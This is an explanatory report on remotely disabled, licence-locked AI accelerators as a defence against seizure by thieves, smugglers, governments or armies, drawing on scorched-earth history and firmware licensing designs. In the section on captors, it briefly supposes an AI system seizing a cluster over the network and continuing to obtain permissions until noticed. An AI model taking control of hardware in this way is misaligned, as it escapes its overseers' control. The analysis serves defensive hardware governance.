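# Remote disabling and tamper-resistant chips as a defence against the seizure of AI hardware

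## What it means to deny value to whoever seizes AI hardware

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centres. Accelerators are expensive and scarce, and they work for anyone who can power and cool them. Thieves steal them, smugglers carry them past export controls, and a government or an army could seize a whole building full of them. Engineers and policy researchers have therefore proposed accelerators that stop working unless a key-holder, the person or group with certain secret keys, keeps giving permission. The idea resembles scorched earth, the practice of burning one's own crops so that an invader finds nothing to eat. Proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip factories if China invades are a modern example of a similar approach. Locking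 a chip differs from destroying it because the chip could still work for an owner who got it back.

### The hardware and what it holds

Training a large model takes far more computation than one accelerator can supply, so operators link thousands of them into a cluster with fast connections. The largest data centres under construction in the mid-2020s cost billions of dollars and house hundreds of thousands of GPUs, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). By then, the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than fourfold a year for a decade. Supply depends on very few companies: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML and a few others make the machines that TSMC uses. Someone who cannot buy a large cluster has few other ways to get one.

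*If Compute is the New Oil*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US State Department declaration that computing power is to this century what oil and steel were to the last. The comparison fails in one respect, because a chip can be designed to require authorisation before it runs, whereas anyone who has oil can burn it.

Hardware also differs from data and algorithms, which, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, are easy to copy and share around the world, while a chip is a physical thing that one party can keep from another. A seizure therefore gives the captor a machine and takes one from the owner. A lock can cancel the captor's gain, but the owner is still without the machine.

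A seized machine may also hold model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a report for the research institute RAND, treat weights as the core of what the model can do. A captor who copies them can run the model on other machines, so a lock on the chip does not protect weights that lie unencrypted on a disk beside it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose devices that encrypt weights before letting them out, possibly so that only certain other devices can decrypt them. The owner therefore needs to protect the machine and the model separately, and could succeed with only one.

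### Firmware, keys and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device's own memory that runs before anything else. It starts the hardware and controls how the parts work together. Anyone who can replace a chip's firmware can often change what the chip will do, so many devices check new firmware before running it. Personal computers do this with a feature called Secure Boot, and will not start if the check fails. Apple's iPhone has a similar feature, which helps to deter theft, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security.

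A secret key is a number too large to guess. Whoever has it can do something that others cannot, such as decrypt a file or approve a message.

A digital signature uses a matching pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and gives out the public one. The signer computes a number, the signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if someone has altered the message. Nobody can produce a fitting signature without the private key.

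*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a lock that stores only the key-holder's public key in the chip, so a captor who takes the chip apart finds nothing that can sign a permission. To get past the lock, the captor must steal the private key from wherever the key-holder keeps it, break the cryptography, or alter the chip so that it skips the check. Some other functions do require a secret inside the chip. For instance, a chip that proves its identity signs with its own private key, and a captor who extracts that key can make another machine pass for the original.

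### Five captors

A captor is anyone who gains control of accelerators against the owner's will. Captors fall into five kinds, which differ in what they can do to a lock.

| Captor | Moves the chips? | Can open them? | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | Yes, at once | Rarely, though a buyer might | Days or weeks before a sale |
| Smuggler | Yes, across a border | The final customer may | Months or years, in secret |
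| Host government that nationalises | No need to | Yes, if it has or can hire chip laboratories | Years, in the open |
| Invading army | Perhaps | Yes, if its state has the laboratories | Little during the fighting, years if it holds the ground |
| AI system that controls the network | No | Not without human help | Until someone notices and intervenes |

*Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an estimate that thieves took more than $100 million of AI data-centre components between June and October 2026. *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes organised criminals targeting the freight. A thief mostly wants to sell the hardware quickly, so a lock has to stop the buyer from using it.

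A smuggler fits the definition less neatly, because they may have paid for the chips. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Such a smuggler defies the exporting government and perhaps the seller, but there is no robbed owner to raise the alarm. CNAS adds that in late 2024 neither exporters nor US officials could reliably tell who held AI chips after export.

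A host government that seizes a data centre does not have to move the hardware. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's note for investors, observes that a campus tied to one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits generally cannot move, so the state has more leverage once the investors have spent their money. A government that nationalises the site also gets the power supply, the cooling and perhaps the local staff. Unless the chips prevent it, the government can run the cluster from the first day.

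An invading army may find a data centre without electricity or with a damaged roof. Data centres are now within range of wars. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that Iranian drones and missiles made building them in the United Arab Emirates dangerous at the start of summer 2026. Drones and missiles can destroy a cluster, but capturing one takes troops on the ground.

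Petrie and colleagues count loss of human control over AI among the dangers that hardware like theirs might reduce, but an AI system differs from the other potential seizers. If it took over a cluster through the network, it could not physically open the chips, and the owner's engineers could still cut the power at the racks. However, the chips would still be in the right building and requesting permission as usual, so a lock that depends on signs of theft would not be triggered.

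O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that sorts attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind being discovered. The openly adversarial attackers at the far end spend heavily and do not mind discovery. Host governments and invading armies belong in this group. Petrie designs mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly works on chips in its possession as the more ambitious case. Confidence in the protections is therefore lowest against the captors who could take the most hardware.

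### Denial of value, deterrence and punishment

Denial of value means making a seized thing useless to the captor. An owner can also guard the thing, try to recover it or punish the taker, and a US rule of January 2025 helps to distinguish these approaches. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, set conditions for companies that wanted approval to run large data centres abroad with American accelerators. To guard the hardware, companies needed a patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes. They also had to report thefts in transit within 30 days, which at least helps recovery. A company that broke the conditions could lose its approval, a punishment that falls on the operator rather than the thief.

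The same rule required "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips" but did not specify any. Petrie and colleagues cite that clause when they suggest that chips in untrusted jurisdictions should respond to tampering by wiping their memory, or even the data they need to start. The rule covered denial of value only on their reading. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the wider framework as defunct. However, CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a third-party copy of the regulations, still included the clause in August 2026.

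Denying value to whoever seizes the hardware also differs from tracking the hardware and from compensating its owner. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a permission signal that the controlling side could switch off for a diverted batch of chips, and classes it as a restriction on use rather than a better way of tracking. The signal could be switched off even if the owner never learned where the batch went. Quinn Emanuel notes that an investor who wins a treaty claim against a state usually gets money, and seldom an order to reverse the measure. The investor may therefore recover the full price while the state keeps a working cluster.

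The hope that attackers won't seize AI hardware they can't use is an example of what strategists call deterrence by denial. In 1960, the American scholar Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the attacker suffer, from deterrence by denial, which needs "the capability to deny the other party any gains". Robert Rushby quotes the phrase in a literature review for the Royal Australian Navy. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) then set out a framework that joined deterrence to defence, which earlier writers had mostly kept apart.

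Snyder had in mind armed forces that stop an enemy from taking territory. A locked chip takes effect later, after the enemy has captured the territory and the data centre, by making the chips useless to him. Snyder's wording about gains covers this case. Rushby takes a newer definition from the analyst Michael Mazarr, in which denial makes the attack itself infeasible or unlikely to succeed. That definition fits guards and walls better than locked chips. Paul Davis's version fits locked chips most closely, because it requires the adversary to see a credible capability to prevent him from making the gains that would motivate the action.

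Mazarr considers denial generally more reliable than punishment, and Petrie and colleagues argue that enforcement in hardware could work on terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and on states strong enough to resist it. Denial also remains useful after deterrence has failed, because an army that could not be deterred still ends up without a working cluster. Zilincik and Sweijs (2023), in *Beyond deterrence*, treat denial as a strategy in its own right that aims to frustrate the adversary's military power. But deterrence by denial can also shift the threat to other targets. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to securing a car, after which the thief tries an easier one. Someone seeking AI hardware could likewise turn to the many existing accelerators that have no locks.

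### The argument in five premises

The case for locked accelerators as a defence against seizure comes down to five claims:

1. The lock closes when someone seizes the hardware.
2. The captor cannot remove the lock in useful time.
3. What remains is worth little.
4. The captor wanted to use the hardware, and knows all this beforehand.
5. The lock creates no greater danger of its own.

If the lock closes, holds and leaves little behind, the owner has denied value to the captor, even a captor who had never heard of the lock. Deterrence needs the captor's motives and knowledge as well. A rough sum shows how these fit together. Seizing a cluster pays when

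*pU* + (1 − *p*)*S* + *L* > *C*

Seizing a cluster is worthwhile for the captor if *pU* + (1 − *p*)*S* + *L* > *C*, where *U* is the value of working hardware to the captor, *p* is the chance of getting it to work in useful time, *S* is the value of locked hardware for parts or study, *L* is whatever the captor gains from the owner's loss alone, and *C* is the cost of taking the cluster and trying to unlock it. Suppose, for illustration, that a working cluster is worth $1 billion, the captor has a 5% chance of unlocking it, the parts would sell for $100 million, and *L* is zero. The left side is then $145 million, which would tempt a criminal gang but would not cover the cost of a war. But an army that invades for other reasons spends almost nothing extra to take a data centre on its way, and its *L* may be large.

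Whether seized chips shut down depends on what triggers the shutdown. Petrie points out that no "off" command can reliably reach chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place, and so prefers chips that stop working when their permission runs out. This works well against a thief, but much less well against a captor who can keep obtaining new permissions. An AI system on the network, or a government that controls the operator's staff, might do so until the key-holder noticed.

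Seized hardware stays useful to some captors for only a short time. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a cluster big enough for the largest run on the day of its seizure would be a quarter of the necessary size after one year and a sixteenth after two. A lock that held for two years would defeat a captor who wanted to train a leading model, but might only delay one who wanted to run existing models cheaply. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a laboratory that unlocked a few dozen by hand would not defeat the design unless it found a way to unlock the rest. However, CNAS warns that makers of commercial locks do not usually design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

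The value of what remains also depends on who seized the hardware. A thief can sell the parts, and a state may value being able to study a chip more than being able to run it.

Disabling the chips deters seizure only if the captor wants to use them, which is easy to overlook. A government may nationalise a data centre for its site and power supply, or to gain leverage in negotiations, and an enemy may be satisfied with depriving the owner of the cluster. Even a captor who wants the computation must believe the lock will hold. Zilincik and Sweijs argue, in Rushby's summary, that exercises and demonstrations make a capability to deny easier to signal than a willingness to punish. A key-holder could switch off some chips in front of witnesses, but it would be harder to show that the lock could withstand two years of attack in a state laboratory.

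The power to disable other people's chips is itself worth seizing or abusing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the main objection to remote disabling as political, since it gives one party leverage that many states will find unacceptable. Petrie and colleagues concede that a global regime of this sort could be abused, and would require several major states to approve its rules. Petrie also notes that an attacker could disable the chips permanently, without seizing them, by destroying every copy of the signing keys.

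## Scorched earth and remote disabling compared

### The refineries at Palembang

In the 1930s the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced about as much oil as all of Europe outside the Soviet Union. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941, and then went to war largely to capture the Dutch fields. Dutch troops had orders to wreck the installations before the Japanese reached them. The damage they did and the time Japan took to repair it give a rough measure of how well scorched earth works on industrial equipment.

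Two refineries stood on opposite banks of a tributary near Palembang, on Sumatra: Pladjoe, owned by Shell's local subsidiary, and Sungai Gerong, owned by an American company. According to *Oil & War*, a history by Goralski and Freeburg, Japan landed about a hundred paratroopers at the two plants on 14 February 1942, hoping to capture them before the defenders could destroy them. At Sungai Gerong a Dutch platoon held out long enough to set off its explosives. Pladjoe fell almost at once. Dutch and British troops fought their way back in that afternoon but left the plant nearly intact.

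De Vries describes in *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies* a commander who wanted to wait as long as possible before destroying anything. Influenced by the oil companies, the Dutch had planned only a limited demolition that would spare the main plant. Then, in the middle of the night, an order came to demolish the refinery after all. The troops left in a hurry without damaging the storage tanks, and the Japanese disarmed most of the charges. A week after the landing, New Zealand's Evening Post nevertheless reported in *Ruin at Palembang* (1942) that "Nothing was left intact".

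The Japanese engineers found less damage across the region than they had expected. The repair times below come from *Oil & War*, and the 80% figure comes from de Vries.

| Refinery | Damage | When it ran again |
|---|---|---|
| Pladjoe | Minor | After three months |
| Balikpapan and Pangkalanbrandan | Pumps, instruments and other equipment needed replacing | Limited refining by September 1942 |
| Sungai Gerong | 80% destroyed | January 1943, after about eleven months |
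| Lutong, in northern Borneo | Apparently beyond repair | After more than two years of rebuilding |

The dates are uncertain, since de Vries writes that the Palembang refineries were producing again after six months. Output in 1942 was less than half the 1938 level, according to *Operations by Dutch firms in early independent Indonesia*, so Japan lost the equivalent of more than six months' production. But a year after the first captures, Japan was getting 70% of the region's prewar output.

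Demolition defeats a captor only if the repairs take longer than the captor can wait. Japan had assumed that its stockpile would last two years, and most of the refineries were running again well before then. The repairs also did fairly little harm to oil production in Japan. Its oil companies sent 4,000 employees south, which took away 70% of the industry's workers at home, yet home production fell by only 10% that year.

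Unlike oil, which keeps its value while a refinery stands idle, accelerators go out of date. Suppose again that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and that a captor seizes a cluster just big enough for the largest run of the day. After a delay as long as Pladjoe's three months, the cluster would be about 70% of the size needed for the largest run, and after Sungai Gerong's eleven months, about 28%. A delay that Japan could tolerate might therefore ruin a captor's plan to train a leading model, though not a plan to run existing ones.

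The threat of demolition did not deter Japan either. According to De Vries, Japan used paratroopers partly in response to scorched earth, which had already frustrated it elsewhere, so the threat's main effect at Palembang was to speed up the attack. An army that expected explosives in a data centre would also try to surprise the staff. Surprise helps much less against chips that need a new permission every few days, because they stop working when it expires, even if the staff had no time to act.

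### "Broken Nest" and its critics

In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan and the United States should plan to destroy TSMC's chip factories if China invades. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

"Broken Nest" argues that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. It cites a Chinese analyst's claim that the Chinese military aims to finish an invasion in 14 hours and expects the Americans and Japanese to need 24 to respond. The paper concludes that if the United States cannot be sure of stopping an invasion, it should make Taiwan not worth conquering.

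The next premise is that China needs TSMC. Chinese factories made only 6% of the chips that China used in 2020, and Samsung was the only other company making the most advanced chips. Without TSMC, China's high-technology industries would stop during a war, and the damage would last for years. McKinney and Harris then assume that China's leaders would weigh this loss against the gain from taking Taiwan, because the Communist Party's legitimacy depends on growth and stability at home.

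China must also believe that Taiwan would destroy the fabs. Taiwan's leaders would have good reasons to spare the island's main industry once the war was lost, as the oil companies had at Pladjoe. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the fabs once someone had confirmed an invasion. They also want Taiwan to announce its intentions beforehand, and its allies to prepare a refuge for the engineers who run the fabs. They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. Germany never invaded, though it may have had other reasons.

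An automatic mechanism for destroying fabs prevents hesitation only if it needs no human approval. If officials must confirm the invasion, they can delay, and if sensors confirm it, a false alarm could destroy the fabs in peacetime. Remote disabling can have a much more sensitive trigger, because a false alarm that disables a $1 billion cluster for a day loses the owner a day's work rather than the whole cluster.

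McKinney and Harris call their "Broken Nest" plan deterrence by punishment because China would lose chips that it now buys. The plan would also deny China the technological gain that some people expect from annexing Taiwan. Locking a data centre usually only denies the captor a gain, since a captor who never had the use of the accelerators is no worse off when they stop working. The exception is a host country whose own companies rent computing power there. Otherwise, even a lock that works perfectly would give a would-be captor less to fear than the "Broken Nest" plan.

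McKinney and Harris do not expect the threat to be enough by itself. They combine it with sanctions, preparations for guerrilla resistance and perhaps a signal that the United States would let Japan, South Korea and Australia develop nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to reassure China that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that peace remains tolerable to China.

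The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that semiconductors are not why China wants Taiwan. China wanted the island before semiconductors existed and would want it just as much if it were poor and agrarian. If China invades, it will already have accepted the economic costs. This objection is strong against the claim that burning the fabs would remove a reason to invade, because the fabs were probably never much of a reason. It is weaker against the claim that the threat of losing the fabs would deter China as a punishment. McKinney and Harris anticipated the objection, replying that China has tolerated the status quo for decades while calling Taiwan a core interest, which suggests that its leaders do weigh the consequences of invading.

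The same difficulty arises with AI hardware when an army captures a data centre during a war about something else.

The Council on Foreign Relations also considers the threat harmful before any war begins. In February 2023 Chinese state media accounts began to discuss an alleged American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan", and China's foreign minister repeated the phrase a month later. Such talk may persuade people in Taiwan that the United States sees them as a pawn, and make them less willing to resist. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, had compared destroying the fabs to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Germany. His comparison shows why the idea is so unwelcome in Taiwan, because the ships Britain sank belonged to someone else. An outsider is more willing than the owner to destroy a factory, so the threat is more credible coming from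 an ally, but it also makes that ally harder to trust.

McKinney and Harris themselves expect the Taiwanese to have "grave concerns" about scorched earth. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that destroying TSMC during the fighting would help China, because Taiwan needs advanced chips for the missiles it would use to defend itself. It also cites the "Silicon Shield", the idea that Taiwan's importance to the world's chip supply helps to protect it, and favours an embargo on chip sales to China instead. Locked accelerators avoid part of the military objection, because the defender can keep using them until the permission ends.

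### Switches and spare parts

The most important objection from the Council on Foreign Relations is that destroying the fabs is unnecessary. The fabs depend on machinery and support from a few American and allied companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If those companies stopped helping, whoever seized the fabs could not maintain the equipment, let alone keep up with competitors.

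In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, in a story that TechCentral republished, that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. These are ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest transistors and sell for more than €200 million each. ASML services and updates them regularly, and can shut them down remotely as part of that work. According to the story, ASML reassured Dutch officials that it could do this when they met to discuss the threat, and the Dutch government ran simulations of an invasion.

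All of this comes from anonymous sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the story mentions no test of the switch. It quotes TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, who had told CNN that "Nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". His words could refer to a switch, but they would be equally true if the factory stopped because it lost outside support. There is some reason to think it would, since according to TechCentral's text the machines need such frequent upkeep that they quickly stop without ASML's spare parts.

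A shutdown command and a lack of spare parts could offset each other's weaknesses. The command might work within minutes, but an invader could block it by first cutting the factory's outside connections. Cutting those connections would not relieve a shortage of parts. However, a shortage works more slowly, and the invader can prepare by stockpiling parts or learning to make them, as Japan prepared by sending its own oil workers.

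The owner can also withhold skilled workers. At Palembang the Japanese forced about 150 oil employees to work for almost a year before sending them to prison camps. The local workers who remained could hardly maintain the modern machinery, according to de Vries, and output later fell drastically. The loss of expertise therefore still hurt Japan after its engineers had repaired the damage from the explosives.

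Unlike a fab, an accelerator is a finished product that can run for years without help from Nvidia or TSMC. It needs electricity and cooling, which a host government already has. Withholding spare parts would degrade a captured cluster only as individual components failed. A usage licence makes the chip depend on its key-holder, as a fab depends on ASML for parts, because the licence is a signed permission that expires after a set time or amount of computation. The key-holder can withhold renewals without sending any command to the captured building.

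### Kill switches for exported weapons

In the summer of 2014 the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including helicopters, anti-aircraft cannon and Abrams tanks. ISIS paraded its new weapons and then used them to take the Mosul Dam from less well-armed Kurdish fighters. The United States later bombed equipment it had supplied.

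Jonathan Zittrain, an American scholar of internet law, responded in Scientific American with *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. He suggested that a tank or missile with onboard electronics could have an expiry date, after which it would work only if it received a coded renewal from a satellite. Renewals would arrive routinely unless someone had stolen the weapon. A tank could check its renewal using digital signatures, as a phone does with its software. Zittrain also pointed to permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from activating an American nuclear weapon without the right codes.

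He considered three parties that could control the switch. The first was the army that bought the weapons, which would have let Iraq's government disable the tanks in the ISIS parade. The second was the government that sold them, but this would turn weapons into a service and drive many buyers to other suppliers. The third was the UN Security Council, though vetoes would usually prevent it from using the switch.

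Zittrain worried that a switch might fail when needed, and even more that it might work at the wrong moment, for example if an enemy hacked it. Tank crews start their vehicles without a key or code because keys are too easy to lose in battle. He also thought governments might export more weapons if they believed they could switch them off later. If someone then found an easy way round the switches, the world would be worse off than before.

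In *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the essay without taking a side. Most of the readers who replied used pseudonyms, so their arguments can be judged only on their merits. Several thought that soldiers would never trust a weapon that might not fire. Others preferred explosives, and one pointed out that the military already has a policy of destroying equipment that the enemy is about to capture. That policy needs someone on the spot to carry it out, which makes Mosul an awkward case for it.

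A reader named John Schilling criticised Zittrain's passing suggestion that missiles could use GPS to check their position and work only within a certain area. Devices that jam GPS cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars. If the missile stops working when it loses the signal, an enemy can use a jammer to disarm the rightful users, but if it keeps working, a thief can use one to fire it anywhere. Schilling also asked what would power the clock if someone removed the battery, since missiles may sit in a bunker for twenty years. A data centre is an easier setting because its chips normally have power and a network connection, and a chip that has been off could request a new permission when it starts.

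Other replies argued that someone with enough time could replace the part that blocks a simple weapon from firing, perhaps with hand tools, so the switch might surprise the enemy only once. One reader thought the idea could work only for weapons that rely on a lot of software, such as the F-35 fighter, because a captor who bypassed the switch would still not have a working machine. Accelerators are more like the F-35 than a rifle, because their circuits are far too small to rewire with hand tools and a lock can sit among the circuits that the chip needs to run.

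The battlefield objections are also somewhat weaker for AI hardware. Disabling a cluster by mistake usually costs its owner money, whereas the crew of a tank that fails to start may be killed. The exception would be a cluster that a hospital, a power grid or an army was relying on at the time.

### Burning, disabling and withholding

An owner can thus deny value by destroying the hardware, by disabling it or by withholding something that it needs.

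| | Destruction | Disabling | Withheld supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to hours, once explosives are in place and someone gives the order | Seconds if a command arrives, otherwise when the permission runs out | Slow, as parts wear out and stocks run down |
| Can the owner undo it? | Only by rebuilding | Yes, with the keys | Yes, by resuming deliveries, though neglected machines may need repair |
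| Cost to the owner | The whole asset | Lost working time, and the risk of false shutdowns | Lost sales for the suppliers |
| Why a captor might doubt it | The owner may hope to return | The lock may be weak, or the key-holder may give in | Other suppliers may step in |
| After the defenders have fled | Needs an automatic trigger or an air strike | Works if permissions run out by themselves | Works with nobody on the site |

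Destruction has one large advantage over remote disabling, since a captor cannot easily repair a chip damaged by an explosion. Japan could bring new pumps to Balikpapan, but a state without advanced fabs could not make replacement accelerators. A lock is a single obstacle that leaves the accelerators intact, so a captor who gets past it may get the entire cluster working at once.

Destruction is also the hardest of the three to carry out. Suppose the owner of a $1 billion cluster sees a 40% chance of getting it back after a war. Destroying it costs the owner $400 million on average. If the owner expects the captor's use of the cluster to do $200 million of harm, destruction is not worth it, and a captor who can do the same sum will not believe the threat. Disabling the cluster and restoring it later might cost $10 million, so the owner would gladly do it. In general, the owner will destroy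 the hardware only if

*H* > *qV*

and will disable it if

*H* > *d*

where *H* is the harm the owner expects from the captor's use, *q* is the chance of recovering the hardware, *V* is its value on recovery, and *d* is the cost of disabling and restoring it. The better the owner's hopes of returning, the larger the gap between the two. The oil companies at Pladjoe behaved as the first inequality predicts, since they hoped to come back and wanted the main plant intact.

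Destroying TSMC's fabs would hurt its customers all over the world. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to produce anything. Those customers would press Taiwan and the United States not to destroy the fabs. Remotely disabling one cluster would affect fewer people, and they could get their service back if the cluster were recaptured.

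### What reversibility offers the captor

Remote disabling is a more believable threat than burning the accelerators because it is reversible, but this also means the captor keeps something valuable. Instead of scrap, the captor holds a $1 billion cluster that needs only a key to unlock it, and can try to recover that key in a laboratory, steal it from the key-holder or demand it in negotiations.

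In the earlier example, seizing such a cluster was worth $145 million, given a 5% chance of unlocking it and $100 million of parts. Suppose the owner would pay $300 million to get the locked machines back. The captor would rather sell them to the owner than break them up, which raises the expected value to $335 million. If the owner had instead burnt the cluster and left $10 million of scrap, the captor would get only the $10 million.

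Pladjoe later became the subject of such a bargain. After Japan surrendered in 1945, Indonesian nationalists declared independence, and Indonesian workers occupied the refineries at Palembang. Shell's subsidiary badly wanted Pladjoe back. De Vries describes how the republican governor of South Sumatra offered to let the company take over if it paid the new republic from its profits and hired the workers. The company agreed and regained its refinery in 1946, and the republic gained international recognition, which it urgently needed. The governor would have had much less to offer if the refinery had been ruined.

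A government that seized a data centre could bargain in the same way, and might ask for permissions as well as money. It could offer to release the operator's staff, or threaten the company's other property in the country. If the key-holder were known to give in, seizure would be attractive even if no laboratory could break the lock. Being unable to pay, perhaps because sanctions forbid it, strengthens an owner's bargaining position.

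The key-holder can end the bargaining by making the shutdown permanent. If the captured chips accept permissions from only one signing key, destroying every copy of that key leaves nothing to steal or negotiate over, and the captor would have to defeat the chips' own protections. The key-holder could disable a cluster at once, wait to see whether the owner recovers it, and destroy the key later if recovery looks unlikely. As the chance of recovery falls, the key-holder has less to lose by destroying the key, so the threat to do so becomes easier to believe. In practice, each cluster needs its own key, because destroying a shared key would also stop chips that nobody had seized.

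## Attestation, usage licences and remote disabling

An accelerator will work for a captor as well as for its owner unless its operation depends on a signal that only the key-holder can send. That signal could be an order to stop or a permission to continue, and the choice matters most when a captor disconnects the building from the network. The key-holder also needs attestation to verify which chip a request for permission comes from and whether anyone has changed its software.

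### How a chip proves what it is

Attestation is a signed report by which a chip proves its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered it since the H100, mainly for customers who rent machines and do not want the operator to read their data. Nvidia calls this protected way of running "confidential computing" and publishes few details about it. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the process together from patents, talks and experiments on the part of the software that is open. It works roughly like this:

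1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into tiny fuses on the chip. It also signs a certificate which confirms that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and derives a second key for signing reports. The factory key signs a certificate for this second key.
3. The verifier, a program acting for whoever wants the proof, sends the chip a nonce, which is a random number for one use only.
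4. The chip sends back a signed report with the nonce and 64 records. Each record contains a fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters that component.
5. The verifier follows the certificates back to Nvidia's own, asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.

Without the nonce, a captor could record a good report, alter the firmware, and then send the old report whenever someone asked. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* therefore includes, among the results of a check, whether the nonce in the report matches the one sent.

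A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip is running approved firmware, but not who controls the building. If a government nationalised a data centre and changed nothing inside, the chips would produce the same reports as before.

A bad attestation report does not stop a captor either. According to Nvidia, someone has to mark a GPU as ready for work after attestation, but this step applies only when confidential computing is on. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host computer, the server that the GPUs plug into, can change the confidential computing settings. A captor could therefore turn the feature off and use the GPU as a normal accelerator.

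For attestation to deny a captor anything, the owner must require a good report for something the captor needs, such as the key that decrypts a model or the chip's next usage licence. Even then, the report may not cover the whole cluster. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer can check the processor and the GPUs on Nvidia's B300 systems, but cannot yet get proof of the software and settings that control the switches between them. A key-holder who wanted to license a cluster of a certain size, rather than individual chips, would have to allow for that gap.

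### Fail-open and fail-closed

The simplest kind of remote disabling is a signed command to stop, which a captor can block by unplugging the building's network connection. Even if the network stays connected, a captor who controls the host computer can discard the command, because the GPU receives its messages through the host.

Whether a seized device keeps working after it loses contact with its key-holder depends on its design. A fail-open device keeps running, which helps an owner during a network fault but helps a captor equally. A fail-closed device stops, so a captor who wants to use it must maintain contact with a key-holder who wants to shut it down and can do so by sending nothing.

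Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four and firmware-based licensing in three. They regard cutting the power to a whole facility as a reliable last resort, because all its chips depend on one supply. That is reasonable for inspectors with access to the building, but an owner evicted by a captor can cut the power only if an outside supplier provides it and cooperates.

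A chip that fails closed does not need a permanent internet connection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the chip can check its licence offline, and that the operator can renew the licence whenever there is a connection or someone can deliver a new one by hand. Researchers call this offline licensing.

### Petrie's firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for adding licences to existing accelerators. Petrie wanted the simplest version that a chipmaker could deliver quickly, if possible as a firmware update to chips already sold.

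His licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It contains the number of the chip it is for, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. When the chip starts, it searches its memory for a licence it can use. The licence must contain that chip's number and a licence number higher than any the chip has used before. Its allowance must make sense, and its signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. The chip then records the licence number, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence.

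Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. On a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second, this would last just under six days.

He chose clock cycles because every accelerator can count them and they roughly measure running time. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. If the meter counts arithmetic, a captor can leave the chips idle and save the leftover allowance for an important job, whereas an allowance of clock cycles runs down whenever the chip is on.

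The design needs three hardware features:

- **Firmware verification**, so that a captor cannot load firmware without the licence check.
- **Rollback protection**, so that a captor cannot go back to genuine firmware from before the check existed. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and this number can only rise.
- **Memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard to alter**, for the chip's own number and the record of used licences.

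Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. Petrie therefore estimated that existing chips could support licensing within a year. He thought a proof of concept might take three months and a more robust version six. He compared the task with writing Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which was probably harder because the limits had to distinguish mining from other work.

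A chip may have little room to record which licences it has used. The safest place to record them is in fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and blows one for each licence, each licence must last at least 18 days on average for the chip to last five years. Restarts use up the fuses faster, because in Petrie's design a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence.

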